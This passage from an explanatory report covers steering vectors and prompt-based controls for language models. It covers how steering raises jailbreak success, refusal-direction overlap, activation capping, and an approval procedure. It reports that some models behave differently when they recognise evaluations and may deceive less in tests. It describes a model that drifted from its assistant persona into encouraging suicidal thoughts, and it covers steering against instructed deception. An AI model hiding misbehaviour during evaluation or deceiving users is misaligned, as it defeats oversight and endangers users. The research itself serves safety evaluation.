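| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
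| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

A company that tested only the first two columns would probably have approved the vector for three of the four models. General ability fell significantly in only one of the 20 combinations of model and method, on Qwen2.5-7B. But safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20, by between 5 and 30 points. One method removed the part of its vector that lay along the direction for refusing harmful requests, and safety still fell by 25 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 9 to 12 points in the other models.

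The increase in harmless requests answered did not predict the loss of safety across models, even within a family. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of answering harmless requests rose 32 points and its safety under jailbreaks fell 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose 8 points and its safety fell 28.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-7B's activations. At layer 20, harmful requests inside a jailbreak were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would therefore also make it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they based it on a two-dimensional projection for one model. They found a similar pattern with vectors that made models rely more on a supplied document. Those models did well when the document was relevant but were more easily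 misled by distracting text.

Vectors for behaviours unrelated to refusal can also affect refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used CAA vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how much each vector changed the share of harmful requests that a model answered. The table gives the average absolute change in percentage points, without an attack and with each of two simple attacks.

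| Model | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Correlation with overlap, attack A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | −0.93 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 | −0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 | −0.94 |

In individual cases, steering raised the share of harmful requests answered by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the six models look similar. Under attack A, the average change was about 15 times as large in the 14B Qwen model as in the 3B one, so a company that moved to a larger model in the same family could have a problem that its earlier tests didn't show. Some of this difference may arise because Li, Fastowski and colleagues used the same range of steering strengths in every model, and the same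 strength can be a larger relative dose in one model than in another.

Overlap, the cosine between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, predicted these effects better than the name of the behaviour, which was unreliable. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models answer more harmful requests, as one might expect, but so did steering towards self-awareness in some models, and steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them answer fewer. The last column of the table shows how closely overlap tracked each vector's effect. A vector that pointed partly against refusal usually weakened it, and one that pointed partly along it made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The correlation disappeared in Qwen2.5-3B under attack A, possibly because the vectors had little effect there.

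To test whether overlap with the refusal direction fully explains the side effects, Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the overlapping part from each vector. The side effects shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the missing part. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also reports that removing a single known direction is not enough, but it finds that the harmful and useful parts of a vector occupy separable directions. If so, vectors could be built with less of the harmful part. For now, a small overlap with refusal is a reason to test a vector further, but it does not replace testing under attack.

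### Steering compared with a prompt

A company can also ask for the behaviour it wants in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches in AxBench (2025), a benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept (C), on following the user's instruction (I) and on fluency (F), and the benchmark combines the scores as

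H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The lowest score has the most influence on H. For example, an answer that scores 2 for fluency, 2 for relevance and 0.2 for use of the concept gets an H of only 0.5.

On AxBench, simple prompts beat the steering methods that Wu and colleagues tested. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, report overtaking prompts with a method that replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network. The network reads the current activation h and a description of the concept c, and moves the activation in N steps:

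h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

T sets the steering strength. If v were the same vector at every step, the N steps would add T·v in total, which is ordinary steering. Because v can change at each step and each token, the activation can follow a curve. The table gives H for two Gemma 2 models. HyperSteer uses a network to turn a description into a single steering vector.

| Method | 2B, training concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, training concepts | 9B, new concepts |
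|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Flow-based steering | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

On new concepts, the lead over prompting is 0.253 in the 2B model but only 0.022 in the 9B model, because the larger model follows prompts much better. The 0.022 lead is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 2B result extends about 0.046 either side, and Jin and colleagues took the prompt scores from earlier papers, whose list of new concepts was not public. These problems are far too small to explain the improvement over older steering methods.

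Each trained network works with only one model, so Jin and colleagues had to train 98 million weights for the 2B Gemma model and 255 million for the 9B one, and would have to train another network for a successor. Their recipe reached 0.960 on Qwen3-4B, which suggests that it transfers across families, but they had no score for prompting Qwen, so it is unclear which approach works better on that model. AxBench measures how well a method inserts concepts into text, not whether a control still works when a user tries to defeat it.

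### What developers have reported

A model update can change whether steering or prompting works better. Kurzeja and a co-author at Google DeepMind trained steering vectors to improve Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance on TruthfulQA. In the first version of the model, steering raised accuracy by 16 points, while putting 256 worked examples in the prompt raised it by 4. After the update, steering raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the worked examples raised it to 95%. A team within Google that had preferred the steered answers now preferred the prompted ones, and the researchers ended the project.

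On the multiple-choice test, the vectors still worked, but the new version had become so much better at learning from its prompt that there was no longer a reason to steer it. Vectors that had slightly improved the first version's free-form answers slightly worsened the second's. The researchers also found that reversed answer labels had caused an apparent improvement on a second benchmark, and they came to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

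Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have developed a control that acts only when a model drifts from its usual assistant character. It builds on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used to monitor and steer traits such as sycophancy. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, including consultants and ghosts. They took each model's average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted its average during full role-play. The resulting direction is the assistant axis, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

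Their control, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for an activation's position along the axis d̂:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·d̂) · d̂

If τ is 10, the program adds 3 units of d̂ to an activation at position 7 and leaves an activation at position 12 unchanged. Ordinary steering would push both by the same amount. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre responses without reducing the models' abilities. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its assistant character until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented this.

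The recipe may work across families. The characters fell in a very similar order along the main direction of variation in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. The threshold is much less portable. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B and compared the model's normal answers with thresholds set in English. The average was above the minimum in English but below it in the other 30 languages, and it tended to be further below in languages with less text on the web. A cap set in English would therefore change many ordinary answers in other languages, although Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether this would make the answers worse.

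The direction carried over across languages better than the threshold did. Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages against a role-play jailbreak, scaling the strength to the typical activation length in each language. Steering towards the assistant end reduced clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. At low strength, an axis built in the user's own language did 1.8 points better than the English one. At high strength the two did about equally well, even though their cosine similarity ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. A deployer could therefore start with the English direction but would need a new threshold for each language, even on the same model.

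Developers and outside testers can also use steering in audits. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may not behave as well in normal use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 deceived less in its tests because it recognised them. Auditors can try to suppress that recognition by steering and then see whether the behaviour changes. Steering is easier to use this way than as a permanent control, because an auditor examines one fixed model, can fit a new vector each time, and does not need the steered model to serve customers.

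The same post expresses doubt that simple steering will keep working even for this purpose. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes say that a caracara, which is a kind of falcon, is an owl. In the smaller models, a range of steering strengths produced the wrong answer and left most coding ability intact. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two other questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the usable range also narrowed as model size increased.

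The test was informal, measuring coding ability with five simple problems and using a steering vector from a single pair of sentences. Commenters objected that it tried only the simplest method and should have steered at more layers. The author suspects that a well-known fact is harder to override than a model's guess about whether it is being tested.

The case for steering is stronger when the developer cannot rely on the prompt. A malicious user or operator may control the prompt, but cannot remove a vector that the developer's program adds. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* tested Llama-3.3-70B in settings that gave it a reason to deceive, including a system prompt that told it to. Steering raised a misaligned model's honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 46.2% to 79.4%, which still leaves many dishonest answers. The approach also worked on Qwen3.6-27B, a model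 from a different family.

### A procedure for approving a control

These results suggest that a company should approve each control only for a specific model version and setting. A reasonable procedure has seven steps.

1. Write down the pass marks before testing. They should cover the target behaviour, general ability, refusals of harmless requests and safety under attack.
2. Run the model without the control and sort its errors by type. As in the audio tests of contrastive decoding, a control helps little if the model rarely makes the errors that it corrects.
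3. Measure two simple alternatives: greedy decoding and a carefully written prompt. The control should beat both, or offer something they cannot, such as resistance to a hostile prompt.
4. Refit the control on the new model. For steering, this means building a new vector, checking its signal-to-noise ratio, and searching again for the layer and the relative dose. For contrastive decoding, it means choosing the amateur, the cut-off and the strength again.
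5. Fix the setting and test it on questions that played no part in the search. A random vector of the same length, or a sham change such as always favouring "yes", shows how much of the effect depends on the control's content.
6. Test the side effects at the same fixed setting, with and without attacks, and in every language the company supports.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 after any change to the weights, and at least steps 5 and 6 after a change to the chat template or system prompt.

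The last step also applies to minor updates and closely related models. For example, steering against biased answers worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but had no clear effect in its reasoning-distilled counterpart.

The number of test questions limits what a company can conclude. If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent tests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean results, the rate could still be about 3%. Goyal and Daumé ran 2,500 attack tests, but these combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, so many of the results depend on one another and give less information than 2,500 independent tests would.

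Retesting everything takes a lot of work, and a company that updates its model every few weeks may not manage it. It could first compare the unsteered model, the prompt and the refitted control on a few hundred questions, and run the full tests only if the control still has a clear advantage. The Gemini project would probably have ended after this first comparison.

### An example: one control, two models

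Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses a steering vector to make Model A refuse harmful requests. The vector has length 12 and the activations at its layer have length 40, so the relative dose is 0.30. The company accepts at most 8% harmful answers under attack, a rise of at most 3 points in refusals of harmless requests, and a loss of at most 2 points in general ability. It tests each condition on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

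| Model and control | Harmful answers under attack | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, none | 20% | 4% | 70% |
| Model A, prompt | 11% | 5% | 70% |
| Model A, vector at dose 0.30 | 6% | 6% | 69% |
| Model B, none | 12% | 3% | 76% |
| Model B, old vector at dose 0.06 | 11.6% | 3% | 76% |
| Model B, new vector at dose 0.30 | 5% | 9% | 73% |
| Model B, new vector at dose 0.20 | 7% | 5% | 75% |
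| Model B, prompt | 6% | 4% | 76% |

On Model A, the vector meets all the limits and clearly beats the prompt, so the company approves it. Model B then replaces Model A. Model B's activation vectors have the same number of entries, so the old vector loads without an error. But activations at that layer have length 200 in Model B, which reduces the dose to 0.06.

With the vector, 11.6% of Model B's answers are harmful. That is two fewer in 500 than Model B gives without it, a difference that could be chance. The company could easily miss this failure if it compared the 11.6% only with Model A's 20% without a control, because the vector would still seem to be helping.

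The company then builds a new vector from Model B's activations and restores the dose to 0.30. Harmful answers fall to 5%, but the refusal rate on harmless requests rises by 6 points and general ability falls by 3 points, exceeding both limits. At a dose of 0.20, the vector meets every limit, with 7% harmful answers. The prompt also meets every limit, with 6%. With 500 requests, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points, so the test cannot show which is more effective.

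The prompt is easier to maintain and refuses slightly fewer harmless requests, so the company has little reason to keep the vector unless it expects attackers to control the prompt. If it keeps the vector, it needs to test the dose of 0.20 once more on new requests, because it chose that dose after seeing the results on these.
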